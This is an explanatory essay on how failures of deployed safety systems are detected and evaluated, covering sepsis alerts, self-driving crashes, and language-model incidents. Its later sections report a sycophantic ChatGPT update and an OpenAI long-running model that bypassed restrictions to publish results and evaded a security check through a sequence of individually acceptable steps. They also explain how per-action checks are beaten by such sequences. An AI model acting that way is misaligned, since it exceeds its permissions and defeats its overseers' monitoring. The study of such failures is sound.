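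The answers treated as correct may also be unreliable. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as not having it. If the model also failed to flag that patient, the evaluation would record the miss as a correct result.

### Treatment that changes the answer

When doctors act on a model's alert, they can change the outcome it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond and prevent 30 of these cases. The records then show 30 true alerts instead of 60, so the model appears to have become less accurate. A monitor might raise an alarm, and engineers might retrain the model on data in which treatment kept many high-risk patients well.

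Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy of Epic's new version. It could also have favoured the new version over the old one, since only the new one was sending alerts. They suggest the effect was small because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

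Running a model silently avoids both problems, because doctors can't react to scores they don't see. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this before a hospital starts using a model in a new setting. Silent testing is harder once the model is in use. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### What would have happened otherwise

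Accurate alerts don't necessarily save lives. To find out whether they do, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study by Adams and others of another sepsis system, TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient visits. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not.

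Comparing alerts that doctors chose to act on quickly with alerts that they didn't can make a quick response seem to save lives even when it has no effect. Suppose half of 1,000 alerts concern patients with a simple infection, of whom 5% die, and half concern patients with several illnesses, of whom 15% die, whatever the doctors do. If doctors respond quickly to 70% of the simple cases and 40% of the complicated ones, mortality is 8.6% after a quick response and 11.7% otherwise. The difference of about three percentage points arises only because doctors responded quickly to more of the simple cases. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down.

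It is sometimes clear what would have happened without a safety system. In 2016, the F-16's ground-collision system, which backs up a human pilot rather than an AI, saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness. Without it, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed. The benefit of a sepsis alert is rarely this clear, because another doctor might have recognised the illness an hour later, and many patients recover anyway.

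When individual cases can't settle the question, hospitals can decide at random which patients' alerts staff will see. The two groups of patients are similar, apart from chance differences, so any clear difference in outcomes is due to the alerts. Researchers have run randomised evaluations of sepsis warnings, including one by Tarabichi and others in an emergency department. In 2021, however, Wong and colleagues wrote in their study of the 24 hospitals that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to reliably improve patient outcomes. Their 2026 study of Epic's new version was not designed to measure whether that version affected mortality. The same kind of trial could test a failure monitor. Engineers would receive its alarms for only some models, chosen at random, and a separate safeguard would have to protect the people who depend on the others.

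## Case reports of failures in operation

Investigators who reconstruct a single failure can often see which safeguard broke down and when, which averages over thousands of hospital stays can't show. The best-documented cases involve self-driving cars, whose failures public agencies investigate. Most of what is known about language model failures comes from the companies that run the models.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

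On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a second-by-second account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and it had several safeguards. It could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and a camera filmed her. The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

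Uber's system could brake in an emergency too, but it waited one second if avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking. Uber added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her. If hard braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the system braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. It never braked hard just to make an impact less severe.

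| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | 45 mph | The label switched between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The system planned to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The system detected an emergency, and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ended and the alert sounded |
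| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator began to steer |

The system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so the changing labels kept it from detecting that the woman was walking across the road. The design also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators had encountered such people during tests.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people supervise a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in automatic mode. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it began assigning both jobs to one person. The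 camera recordings contained evidence of inattention, but supervisors rarely watched them and had no alarm to alert them to it.

Removing the delay alone might have made little difference. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² over that distance would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the system also prevented deceleration from increasing by more than 5 m/s² each second, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

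The Volvo's own braking system would probably have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. But the British organisation Thatcham Research also restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

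Uber stopped its road tests the next day. When it resumed them nine months later, it had removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s² per second. The system now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's safety systems could stay on, put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. It reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking. But it was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so this result doesn't show how many false alarms the delay had prevented at higher speeds.

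### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineering consultants.

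The car was unoccupied, and its safeguards included emergency braking for any obstacle, software that classified collisions, and a fallback manoeuvre of pulling over and stopping. A remote team in Arizona could connect to the car's cameras and microphones but didn't watch it continuously.

The car could have avoided the woman if it had braked when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It sent the command to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. An error in its map contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to pull over.

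A safety channel must have a safe state to put the system into. With a woman under the car, the safe state was to stay still. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

Another monitor limited the harm. It compared the car's motion with what the controls should have produced, so it worked without recognising a person. The woman's body resisted the car's movement until a wheel spun, and the software detected the mismatch and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

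The remote team connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed the team's permission to move. Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work out for itself that the car had dragged the woman, which it did only early the next morning.

Cruise later published the law firm's main findings. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play a video that showed it, but connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped all its driving, updated the software through a recall in November, and created a chief safety officer role. The chief executive left, as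 did nine other people whose departures Cruise linked to its response to the incident.

The failure came from a design that had no adequate response to this situation. The consultants found no broken hardware or software. Both reports excluded safety engineering practices from their scope, so they are of little use for judging whether the software update was enough.

### Waymo's cars and school buses, 2025–2026

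American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. The company's notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped or were stopping, then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded away its stop sign. It also mentions features that keep the cars from delaying buses. These features may have interfered with the rule that the cars stay stopped.

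Cameras outside Waymo's control recorded many of these failures. Good Morning America reports that cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, captured at least 19 incidents after the school year began in August, none with reported injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a car in Atlanta. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo released the affected software on 20 August and replaced it on 5 November, so the faulty version was in use for about eleven weeks.

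On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district to reassure it about the software updates. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district counted five more incidents after that letter and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company says it considers its fixes sufficient. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which consisted of a software update.

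The problem seems to have continued after the recall. The NTSB opened its own investigation into an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 and similar ones, and as of early September it had not determined the cause. Without the bus cameras, the district would have had no independent way to check whether the November update had worked.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT, 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

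OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the tests didn't stop it. Users soon noticed, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints, including reports that the model had supported delusions. OpenAI had kept an earlier version and began restoring it on 28 April, three days after the release.

This response was quick partly because the company didn't have to find the cause first. An old version that still works is a form of redundancy that protects against faults introduced by the update, although restoring it can't undo advice that people have already followed.

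Sycophancy is hard for an automatic monitor to detect. A flattering answer may contain no factual errors and may please the user, so a fact checker could pass it and user ratings might even rise. OpenAI promised to change the model's training and instructions and to add guardrails for honesty. Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's first statement relatively thin but praised the second for describing in detail how the company creates and tests updates.

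### Three faults in Anthropic's systems, 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

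Users noticed a decline in Claude's performance that Anthropic's evaluations had missed. Complaints began in early August, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem looked like normal variation at first. Willison quotes the company's notices, which date one fault from 5 August to 4 September. It affected a small percentage of requests to one model and grew worse from 29 August. Another fault affected the same model and a smaller one from 26 August to 5 September.

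A monitor can miss such a fault if it checks too few answers. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are normally bad, and a fault spoils another 1%. If engineers check 1,000 answers at random, the share of bad ones will typically vary by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction by chance, which is more than the fault adds. They would need to check several thousand answers to detect the change reliably. The decline may still be obvious to people whose requests go to a faulty server.

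Overlapping faults also make complaints harder to interpret, because users report different symptoms at different times. According to InfoQ, Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company reported on 12 September that it had identified the causes and taken measures against each. It closed the incident on 17 September and announced changes to its internal processes. The repair took a month, whereas OpenAI began withdrawing its update after three days. One difference is that OpenAI's problem began with a single release, which it could reverse.

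### OpenAI's long-running model, 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure that the company dealt with before any public release. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that can work on its own for very long periods. It had put the model through its usual evaluations, and it ran the model in a restricted environment and monitored its use.

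Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this model often kept trying. In one evaluation, the model was told to post results only to an internal chat service. It instead followed a public benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, bypassing the restrictions that should have prevented this. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. In another case, the model got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

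Checks on single actions are weak against such sequences. Suppose an airline's assistant may refund at most €200 at a time. Five refunds of €190 to the same customer would each pass, although they total €950.

OpenAI paused access to the model, though it doesn't say when, or whether a monitor or an employee first noticed the problem. The company built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

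To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, though OpenAI gives no numbers. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. One was a command to stop every process the model could stop on a machine, but it timed out before running, so the low rating was partly due to luck. The test also used situations OpenAI already knew about, and the company notes that the model doesn't necessarily repeat its behaviour in a replay. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

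OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it traced an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to its own agents. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates its own discovery and the start of containment to 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the incident as one reason for strengthening the company's monitoring and containment.

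### Who noticed, and which link broke

A safeguard has to detect the failure, alert a person or system able to act, and produce a response that limits the harm. The table shows which of these steps failed in each case.

| Case | Who or what noticed | When | Main break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | The car's software | 1.2 seconds before impact | Alarm and response |
| Cruise | Remote staff and a motion monitor | Within seconds | Detection and response |
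| Waymo | Cameras on school buses | Within weeks | Detection and response |
| GPT-4o | Users | Within three days | Detection |
| Claude | Users | Within days, but the repair took a month | Detection |
| Long-running model | Not stated | Not stated | Detection before use |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI traced it after Hugging Face's disclosure | A week after it ended | Detection and containment |

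People or cameras outside the operating company played a large part in detecting the failure in four of the seven cases. Similarly, nurses noticed the excess of sepsis alerts in hospitals in 2020. Users are good at noticing obvious failures, such as absurd flattery. They are worse at recognising a small decline as a fault, and a passenger in a Waymo car may not know that the car should have waited for the bus.

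In the two crashes, safeguards also failed after a problem had been detected. Uber's software detected the emergency, but its designers had deliberately set it to hold back the alarm and the brakes. Only the operator could then have prevented the crash, and she would probably have had time if she had been watching the road. Cruise's remote staff were paying attention and understood the situation within seconds, but the car was already moving when they connected.

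With the language models, companies had more time to respond but often detected the problem late. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o as soon as it accepted that something was wrong, while engineers working on Claude first had to separate three causes. Even a company that can roll back quickly has to know when to do it, and both companies learned this largely from complaints.

Several failures also began with a measure that had a sensible purpose. Uber's delay was meant to prevent needless emergency stops, and Cruise's pullover was meant to clear the road. An engineer who reviewed either measure by itself might have approved it, because the danger became apparent only when the measure was combined with another problem, such as a distracted operator or a misclassified collision.

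### Missing rates and invisible successes

Case reports can't show how often failures happen. The 19 incidents in Austin would be a failure rate of 1.9% if Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses there, but only 0.019% if they had met 100,000. To tell whether the November update helped, investigators would need the number of encounters before and after it. Five incidents in a few weeks could be an improvement if the cars had met many more buses in that time.

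The reports also contain few of the failures that safeguards prevented. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and a fair judgement of the braking delay would have to include the needless emergency stops it avoided on those trips. Such stops can be dangerous too, because another vehicle may run into the back of the car. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents in automatic mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't attribute these collisions to sudden braking.

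The cases described here exaggerate the role of outsiders. If a monitor detects a bad update within minutes and the system restores the old version, the company has little reason to publish anything and journalists have nothing to report. OpenAI's account of its long-running model is unusual because it describes a problem the company handled internally, though some of the consequences had already become public.

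Some accounts are also easier to check than others. The NTSB examined Uber's recorded data itself and published its reasoning. Cruise paid for the investigations of its crash, although they were critical of the company. The details of the GPT-4o, Claude and long-running model failures come mainly from the developers, who chose which examples to describe and whether to include figures. Developers can report only the failures they find. OpenAI says it observed no serious circumvention, but its new monitor may have missed some.
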